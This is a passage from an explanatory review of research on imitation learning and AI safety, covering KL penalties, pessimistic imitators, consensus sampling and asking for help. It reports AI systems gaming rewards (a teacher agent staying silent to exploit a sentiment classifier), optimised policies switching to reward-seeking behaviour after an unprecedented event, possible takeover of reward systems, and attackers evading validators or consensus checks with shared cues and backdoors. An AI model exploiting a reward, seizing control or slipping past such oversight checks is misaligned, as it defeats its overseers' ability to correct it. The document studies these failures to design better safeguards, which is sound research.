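Cohen and Hutter first reply that there is no reason for the subroutine to develop the beliefs in the second step, because training favours the subroutine only if it improves the current prediction. A model of its own actions that ends when the prediction is complete would be enough for this, and would be simpler than one in which the actions go on to change the world. They accept that the network has to represent the outside world to predict people, but claim that it need not represent its own effects on that world.

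Their second reply is that the subroutine could not stop training from removing it. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the subroutine only approves the result, which a constant "yes" would do equally well. They expect training to replace the subroutine with something simpler, or to put its parameters to better use. Choosing whether to approve gives the subroutine almost no control over how training changes thousands or millions of parameters.

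Cohen and Hutter call this grounds for serious doubt, not a conclusive argument, because the argument depends on the network's design. If the same parameters both imitate people and decide whether to do so, training can't simply delete the deciding function. They still expect that function to fade, just as a network trained to identify objects in images and artists in recordings would gradually lose the second skill if the recordings stopped.

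Whether an unused function fades quickly enough is an empirical question. A parameter that doesn't affect any output during training has a gradient of zero, so the loss neither preserves nor removes it. Engineers usually add a penalty on large weights, which would shrink such a parameter, but how much would depend on the penalty's strength and the length of training. The first reply may also be weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train and deploy them.

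### The Cartesian demon

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how a predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data could be manipulated. In some of these explanations, intelligent beings in another universe broadcast the data, hoping that a predictor somewhere will come to treat them as its source. They then insert errors that serve their interests, and a predictor that relied on this explanation would reproduce those errors. Christiano thought this was possible for real AI systems but not likely.

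The explanation seems far too elaborate to compete with the ordinary one, but "intelligent beings pursuing their interests" might take few bits to describe. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings also have to choose what to broadcast. Suppose they pick at random from a collection of worlds worth influencing. If it takes k bits to pick out Earth from that collection and m bits to pick out the right people on Earth, the two explanations have these lengths:

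- with the beings: (bits to describe the beings and their scheme) + k + m
- without them: (bits to describe the collection of worlds) + k + m

The k and m cancel, so the beings help only if describing them and their scheme takes fewer bits than describing the collection directly. Cohen and Hutter think the beings and their scheme take many more. With 50 extra bits, the odds against the beings would be about 10¹⁵ to 1. Cohen and Hutter add that if the demon were the simpler explanation, people should believe it about their own lives too.

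Nobody can count these bits, so the disagreement is hard to settle. It is also unclear how much the disagreement matters for neural networks, which do not consider every possible explanation. However, Cohen and Hutter's comparison assumes that the predictor can represent the true explanation. A network too small to simulate a human brain can only compare approximations, and an approximation that predicts by reasoning towards a goal might do better than one that copies the brain directly.

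### The other three arguments

Cohen and Hutter also respond to two arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and one implicit in a story by the essayist Gwern Branwen:

- **Attention director:** A good predictor needs a part that decides what to compute, and this part might seek control of the world to improve its predictions, but Cohen and Hutter reply that it would have no reason to model any effects beyond the computation.
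- **Rational subroutine:** An imitator of people who plan must itself be able to plan, but they reply that working out a plan inside a computer is different from carrying it out.
- **Character destiny:** A text imitator might continue a story in which an AI takes over the world, but they reply that human authors don't know how to do this, so an imitation of their writing wouldn't contain a plan that works.

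### How far does good imitation extend?

None of these replies challenges the fourth step of the main argument, that an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well. But the evidence for that step comes from situations like those in the training data, while the argument's conclusion is about a situation where taking control is possible. There is no record of how humans behave in such a situation.

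A low average error does little to show that an imitator would stay safe in new situations. Suppose an imitator is wrong on one decision in a million under the training distribution, and one training example in ten million involves an opportunity to seize great power. The imitator could be wrong on all of those examples, and they would make up only a tenth of its errors.

The argument also relies on a bad imitation being easy to recognise. But during training, the loss can compare the imitator with a person only where somebody recorded what the person did. People could still notice strange behaviour after training, but by then the system would already be acting.

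If "advanced" means that the system imitates people accurately everywhere, the fourth step is true by definition, but a high score on held-out data no longer shows that a system is advanced. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures come from wrong behaviour after a change in the inputs, and that such changes are inevitable in general settings. He therefore proposes research on how to detect these changes.

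None of this shows that an imitator would behave badly. Cohen and Hutter can reply that human behaviour has causes, such as attachment to other people, and that a model that has learned those causes would apply them to new situations. This may well be right for many situations, but only if the model has learned the causes rather than other cues correlated with them.

### Random errors and systematic errors

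If an imitator's errors were random, they would rarely add up to a catastrophe. Suppose taking control requires 50 unusual actions in the right order, and the imitator takes each by mistake with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all 50 is 10⁻¹⁵⁰. But if one cue in the input makes all 50 actions likely, the chance of the whole sequence is about equal to the chance of encountering that cue.

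Errors from non-robust features are systematic, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two imitators trained on the same human records might therefore make the same mistake on the same input, and so be poor checks on each other.

The failures in experiments so far have been simple. Classifiers gave wrong labels, and the adversarial patterns that Kalra and colleagues added to camera images mostly made robot policies fail at their tasks. No experiment of this kind has produced a long, skilful sequence of harmful actions. Non-robust features are a reason to expect errors that recur and spread across copies, but not to expect those errors to form a plan.

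### Evidence of competent divergence

The closest evidence of skilful behaviour with the wrong aim comes from experiments on goal misgeneralisation. In one, by Shah and colleagues, an agent skilfully followed its partner to the wrong spheres. That agent learned by reinforcement learning, which may produce goal-directed behaviour more readily than copying one action at a time does. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can stay skilful when a change in its situation leads it to pursue the wrong aim, but not how often this happens in imitators.

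Cloned robot policies provide some more direct evidence. When the camera's position led Xing and colleagues' robot to pick the wrong bag, the arm still moved competently, and the robot had been trained without reward. However, the divergence was limited in that the policy still performed a task a person had demonstrated, though at the wrong time.

A similar failure in an imitator of human text or office work could still be serious. The records include people who deceive, break into computers and plan attacks, so an imitator could do any of these competently in a situation where the people it was supposed to imitate would not. Nobody has demonstrated taking control of humanity, so an imitator would have to combine demonstrated skills into something new to do it. Developers want advanced imitators to be able to combine skills in new ways, because they could not solve new problems otherwise,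 but this ability would also make them more dangerous.

### When the people are unsafe

Even a perfect imitator would be only as safe as the person it imitated. Some AI safety researchers worry that human judgement has its own training distribution, made up of ordinary lives among other people, and that it could fail outside it. They call these dangers human safety problems. Someone who suddenly gained enormous power might find that their moral habits no longer applied. AI systems might also offer people irresistible new entertainment, or find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, much as an attacker finds an adversarial image.

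An imitator could easily end up in circumstances stranger than any person has faced. It might receive evidence that it is a computer program, that it has many copies, or that the childhood it remembers never happened. A real person who learned this might panic, and so might an accurate imitator.

People may cope better than image classifiers do, because they can notice that a situation is unfamiliar, stop to think and ask others for advice. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. But cults and conspiracy theories show that humans can already badly mislead some people, and a capable AI system could search for persuasive arguments much more thoroughly.

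Some people are dangerous in ordinary circumstances too. In the forum discussion, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that certain extremist groups want mass death, and that imitators trained on their behaviour could share this aim. Grilo replied that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate people in general, who overwhelmingly don't want to cause extinction.

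Imitating people in general reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If one writer in 10,000 would welcome a catastrophe, an accurate imitator of all writers would respond like such a person in about 100 of every million conversations. It would have only human abilities in those conversations, and copies of it in other conversations might help to detect or oppose what it did. But Cohen and Hutter's second step, that very few people would accept extinction, offers less protection when millions of copies of a system are running.

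### People keep learning

A person who works on a hard problem for months learns along the way, but most imitators have fixed parameters once their training ends. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this deeply limits imitation, because the network would have to reproduce, using only its temporary activations, what millions of changes to a learning system would achieve.

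To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines a language model trained only on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks as input. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, although a person with the same books could do so after some weeks or months. He acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

One objection to Byrnes's post is that a language model can write notes and use them later. Within a single step, information passes through a fixed number of layers, but a written note goes back in at the first layer, so a long series of notes allows much longer chains of reasoning. The model's stored activations might then serve the same purpose as changed parameters. Byrnes replies that the notes are just another textbook, which the model has to make sense of from the beginning at every step, using the same fixed parameters.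 He argues that better notes won't help if understanding linear algebra takes more steps than the network has layers.

The objector agrees that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thinks reinforcement learning could teach them to write notes that suit their own early layers. We can't tell from today's assistants whether imitation alone is enough, because developers have also trained them in other ways.

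Others expect a technical solution soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

A solution might not preserve the safety argument. If the new method learns from something other than human behaviour, such as success at a task, the system is no longer a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't cover it. A better imitation method might instead copy the way people learn, including how their values change with experience. The imitator would then have to stay accurate as its knowledge moved further from anything in the original recordings.

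In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes credits imitation with making helpful and honest behaviour easy to obtain from present language models. He is pessimistic about the safety of future AI because he expects later systems to get their abilities from reinforcement learning instead, and to lose this advantage.

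## Optimising from an imitator, and imitators that ask for help

Reinforcement learning can make a language model more capable than the people it learned from, but it can lead the model to exploit mistakes in the reward. A common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original imitator. Cohen and colleagues call the principle behind this penalty "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". They argue that the penalty can fail because the imitator only estimates what a person would do.

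### The KL penalty

KL divergence measures how far one policy departs from another. If π is the new policy and π₀ is the imitator, also called the base policy, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

The divergence is in nats if computed with natural logarithms and in bits if computed with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats. A policy that always takes an action that has probability 0.001 under the base policy has a divergence of 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. The divergence over a run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

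Training then maximises

(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation of the best policy, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

where R(a) is the action's reward. Suppose the base policy presses a certain button 0.5% of the time, and pressing it earns 10 units more than leaving it alone. With β = 10, the odds of pressing rise by a factor of 2.7, so the new policy presses the button 1.3% of the time. With β = 1, they rise by a factor of 22,000, and it presses the button 99% of the time.

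The penalty appeals to safety researchers because no reward could make the new policy press the button if the base policy never pressed it. Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if engineers limit the total variation distance instead, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that weak optimisation changes how often a behaviour occurs in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its frequency under the base policy. Weak optimisation therefore hardly affects very rare behaviours, but strong optimisation can still make one dominant, as in the example with β = 1.

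Cutting-edge language models can no longer be assumed to have this kind of penalty, although Cohen and colleagues wrote that they all did. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for reasoning models, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models need to move far from where they started. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference policy so that training can keep making progress. After several replacements, a policy can be far from the original imitator while still being close to its current reference.

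### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Even a strict penalty limits only the new policy's distance from the imitator, not from the person. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with a single yes-or-no action, pressing a button. The person never presses it, but the imitator presses it with probability 0.005. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has no penalty, but it also presses the button with that probability.

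| Divergence | Value |
|---|---|
| Person from imitator | 0.005 nats |
| New policy from imitator | 0 nats |
| New policy from person | infinite |

Behaviour cloning makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, but its loss hardly increases if the imitator gives a little probability to something people never do. The KL penalty controls KL(new policy ‖ imitator). Safety depends on KL(new policy ‖ human), which is infinite here because the new policy sometimes does something the person would never do. An optimiser can also make that action more likely than the imitator does, and could press the button every time with a divergence of 5.3 nats from the imitator.

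### The novelty theorem

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable rule for predicting what people will do. A rule whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which then rises or falls according to how well the rule predicts the recorded actions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, formalises the preference for simple explanations.

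Now suppose that something easy to describe happens for the first time, such as the calendar reaching the year 2040. The theorem states that for any reward target below the maximum, some policy exceeds the target while staying close to the imitator. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Take any rule for predicting people. Write a second rule that makes the same predictions until the event and then switches to a policy that meets the reward target.
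2. The second rule needs at most Δ extra bits. These describe the event, the reward, the target (in a form that also involves the probability of the history so far) and a small amount of code for finding the policy.
3. The second rule therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Before the event, the two rules make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
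5. Every original rule has a partner that switches, and all the partners switch to the same policy. Together they have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it.

The divergence of the policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or Δ × ln 2 nats. If Δ is 30, that is about 21 nats. The paper's printed bound divides by log 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the printed version gives about 43 nats, which is still a valid bound but looser than necessary.

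A weight of 2⁻³⁰ is about one in a billion. Someone who only samples from the imitator could reasonably ignore a behaviour that unlikely, but an optimiser can make it certain with a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the imitator. The argument for the safety of pure imitation therefore does not apply to optimising from an imitator.

More training data does not directly increase the KL divergence required. It can only include more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and some enormous numbers, such as a billion billion, have very short descriptions. An agent can also imitate the base policy while it waits for such an event, which adds no KL divergence,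 and then use its whole KL budget afterwards.

The theorem doesn't show that the high-reward policy would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues base that claim on a separate argument that a sufficiently capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the system that supplies it. If a harmless policy could get nearly as much reward, the theorem would be much less worrying.

### Are neural networks this uncertain?

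The theorem depends on an imitator that stays uncertain about what to do in new situations, but cloned neural networks can become more confident there. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to output an average action and a spread around it, with a smaller spread meaning more confidence. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the spread was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

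This makes the KL penalty very large in unfamiliar situations. If two policies have the same spread σ and their average actions differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1, but 50 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty then keeps the new policy close to what the clone does there, which may differ greatly from what a person would do.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. Reinforcement learning then worked much better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks. But a base policy that is uncertain in new situations also gives an optimiser the most freedom there, and the theorem relies on that freedom. The optimised policy can do almost anything that earns reward in those situations, whereas it would have inherited the guesses of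 an overconfident clone.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model pretrained but not turned into an assistant. An agent built on Mixtral wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

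The researchers found an ordinary KL penalty hard to tune because a weak one no longer constrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one prevented the agent from learning at all. They instead built the agent so that its divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a budget, which they raised gradually to 10 or 20 nats during training.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in return. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Because these exchanges were short, there was room for more of them, which increased the total reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a budget of 10 nats, it was silent less reliably, but it used nearly all of its budget trying to be.

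The agent incurred most of the penalty at the beginning. After a few empty replies, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added little to it. The agent's early lines in effect served as evidence of what sort of conversation this was, much as the imitator with the slot machines treated its own guesses as evidence.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the one from the first-named teacher.

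| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that Mixtral does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to imitate.

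They also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Engineers who monitor only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little KL divergence from the original imitator, but not that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple. It also involved no unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. They ran three agents with a KL limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned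 much less reward than the others.

### Later evidence on KL penalties

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that models trained to reason also diverged most from their base versions in the opening tokens, and much less later, when compared on the same text. A few words at the start seem to have been enough to select a way of working that the base model already had. The result was useful in this case, so a large early divergence is not in itself a sign of trouble.

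According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At the positions where a model trained with DAPO differed most from its base, its most probable token had a base probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases. With another training method, this almost never happened. But a whole sequence of plausible tokens can be extremely unlikely. Twenty choices in a row, each with a base probability of 35%, have a joint probability of less than one in a billion, and making all of them certain produces a KL divergence of 21 nats from the base model.

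Tests of whether the penalty prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, have mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to earn high scores from a judge model, then scored it with a stronger judge. Reward hacking was similar with no penalty and at all four penalty strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trained agents to operate software through its screens, a small penalty made training more stable and made test scores a better predictor of success on live tasks, so the penalty can evidently help with training even when it doesn't fix a bad reward.

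How much the penalty helps also depends on the errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if enormous errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can get arbitrarily high average reward while staying close to the base policy and being no more useful than it. For example, if one reply in a million has a reward that is too high by a million units, making such replies a thousand times as common adds about 1,000 units to the average reward but increases the KL divergence from the base policy by only about 0.006 nats. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, for which the penalty works better, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails.

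*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaces KL with chi-squared divergence and applies it to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. This often prevented reward hacking better in the paper's five test environments, because chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviours much more heavily. If the base policy gives a behaviour probability q, the penalty for making it certain is ln(1/q) under KL but (1/q) − 1 under chi-squared divergence. For a probability of 2⁻³⁰, that is about 21 under KL and about a billion under chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviours just as heavily when they would be improvements.

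### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. They use one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

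| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In this example, the imitator acts by itself with a probability of 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps as plausible each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, it keeps the first three and drops the fourth, which would need a weight of at least 0.05. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

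Cohen and colleagues summarise the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator's probability for an action cannot exceed the person's. An action the person would never take therefore gets a probability of zero, whatever probability the other models give it. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is also at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Rules that switch after a new event no longer help an optimiser, because one plausible model is enough to rule out the resulting actions.

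The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, the chance of ever losing it is at most 1%. Unlike most earlier theory, the proof does not require the world to reset after mistakes. It makes no assumptions about how the world responds to actions, although some of the guarantees require the world to respond to an action the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it.

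The guarantee is weaker for events that people cause rarely rather than never. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's probability of causing an event approaches zero as the person's does, but their bound may fall very slowly. The person's probability might have to be far below one in a million to guarantee that the imitator's is below one in a million.

### How often would it have to ask?

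The imitator asks less often over time. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step and there are |A| possible actions, then the sum of θ³ over all future steps is on average at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is about 5 × 10³¹. The imitator could therefore ask for help at every step for as long as anyone could run it and still satisfy the bound.

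The imitator did much better in a small simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of how the agent chooses. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which included a request, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

Real people are much harder to model. The set of candidates has to include the person's actual policy, and choosing α requires an estimate of that policy's initial weight. Nobody knows how to carry out the method for a large network, even approximately. One could train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives each action, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong reason to think the networks cover all the important explanations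 of the data. The method could also prevent a system from doing anything far beyond human ability, and someone has to be available to answer the system's questions.

Asking for help cannot work without some assumption about how experience carries over to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent facing irreversible mistakes must in general either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that the agent can do well while asking less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

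*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is a good guide to similar ones, and asks for help when it has seen nothing similar enough. Its average loss per step, compared with the mentor, shrinks towards zero. With n dimensions and T steps, the bound on this loss falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is very slow when situations have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

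### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that works with existing models. Given k models, of which at least s are supposed to be safe, a program

1. picks a model at random and draws an output from it;
2. finds the probability that every model gives to this output;
3. accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k;
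4. tries again if it rejects the output, and gives no answer after R failed attempts.

For the two models in the table, with s = 1 and R = 1, this produces A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.1 and no answer with probability 0.7, the same as the pessimistic imitator. With R = 3, the probability of no answer falls to 0.34. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, so extra attempts weaken the guarantee.

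Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did so in 30 trials at any setting, and with four attempts it always gave an answer. The hidden-number source was easy to catch because it gave its own pictures a probability of 1. Long texts are harder because even safe language models may give very different probabilities to the same page, and consensus sampling would then rarely answer.

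*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same caution to predictions of harm. It proposes choosing, from several plausible theories of the world, one that predicts a high probability of harm, so that the true probability is unlikely to be higher.

### Stopping when the dynamics change

A person may be available to take over but not to answer a question at every step. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies policies that can stop partway through a run, which it calls selective imitation. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from a training environment. Actions have different effects in the test environment, and there the learner has only recordings of the situations the expert visited, without the actions. Dashcam videos from a new city, for example, show the road but not the steering commands.

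A good selective policy should rarely stop in the training environment and should lose little compared with the expert in the test environment before it stops. Goel and colleagues call these requirements completeness and soundness. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when policies have no randomness:

1. Find all the policies in a given class that match every demonstration, and choose one to run.
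2. Using the recordings from the test environment, choose a small group of the others as validators.
3. Run the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stop.

The expert's own policy is among those that match the demonstrations. If a validator objects before the chosen policy first departs from the expert, every action up to the objection is one the expert would have taken. The researchers prove that a small group of validators, whose size does not depend on the length of the run or the number of candidate policies, can nearly always object in time.

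The number of demonstrations needed does not depend directly on the length of the run either, but it can be large. With a million candidate policies, it takes about two million runs from each environment to guarantee with 95% confidence that the stopping rate is at most 10% and the loss is at most 10% of the maximum. For policies that choose at random, SeqRejectron adds up small differences between the probabilities and stops when the total passes a limit, which requires even more data.

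The experiments used a simplified version that learned from only 30 demonstrations, and the expert took over whenever the policy stopped. The third column shows how far this closed the gap between the cloned policy and the expert.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Training-environment runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| *Crazy Climber* | harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
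| *Freeway* | harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| *Space Invaders* | harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 40% of normal motor torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Some of these gains came from the expert's help. SeqRejectron does not limit how often the policy stops in the test environment, and after a large change the policy can stop in nearly every run. Choosing validators carefully helped only in the pendulum task. In the other four tasks, randomly chosen validators did about as well.

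Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. For the walker, validators that were just more clones of the expert closed 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with the chosen policy on the test recordings closed 51%. In one version of *Freeway*, the expert took the same action in every training situation, so all the clones learned to do that and never stopped.

SeqRejectron also helps only when the change produces unfamiliar situations. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start of a run, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed resembled those in training.

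### Would either method notice a shared cue?

Both methods depend on disagreement. For example, the road rule and the grass rule disagree on a road that bends left where the edge of the grass bends right.

| Plausible models | Lowest probability of left | Lowest probability of right | Pessimistic imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road rule and grass rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% of the time |
| Two grass rules | 0.01 | 0.99 | never |

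If the set contained both the road rule and the grass rule, the pessimistic imitator would almost certainly ask for help, and SeqRejectron would stop if the road rule were a validator. If the set contained two grass rules instead, the car would follow the grass without asking or stopping. The same applies to a faint pattern that an attacker has reversed.

In theory this can't happen, because both methods assume that the person's own policy is among the candidates. If all the plausible models agree and one of them is correct, they are all correct. A shared cue becomes dangerous when engineers replace the full set of candidates with a few trained networks. These are likely to share cues, since networks tend to learn simple, easily available cues and adversarial examples often transfer between them. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against a backdoor planted in one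 model than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent would notice that a familiar cue had changed. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent in CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. In tests the coin was somewhere else, and the agent could ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It rarely asked when it met the coin, and usually asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random times worked better than asking when uncertain.

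To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The helper that used the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The helper that used the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was in view and 13.4% when it wasn't, so it was not responding to the coin. They conclude that the agent did not represent the coin. An agent like this can't become uncertain about something that doesn't affect its internal features.

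Imitators may sometimes retain the relevant cue. The bird classifiers that relied on backgrounds had still learned to recognise the birds, so a validator trained to disagree could have used that information. SeqRejectron trains such validators on recordings from the test environment, which works only if the change appears in those recordings. An attacker could therefore evade the validators by choosing a pattern after the recordings are made.

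*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training is unlikely to produce this by chance. Shared non-robust cues could weaken this argument because they cause systematic errors.

Adding more varied models would catch more shared cues, but the imitator would also ask for help more often. For almost any new image, a flexible enough set includes some model that disagrees with the others, so the imitator would ask all the time. Plaut and colleagues' agent, which measures similarity, has a related problem. If it compares pixels, an image with a faint adversarial pattern is still close to the original, and copying the mentor's action there would be right. If it compares a network's internal features, the altered image may look like a familiar example of something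 else, and the agent would copy the wrong action without asking.

Adding an adversarially trained network to the set of models would help modestly. This network would often disagree with the ordinary ones about an image in which an attacker had reversed a faint cue, and the imitator would then ask for help. But the network might still steer by the grass, so the set would also need a model that steers by the road.
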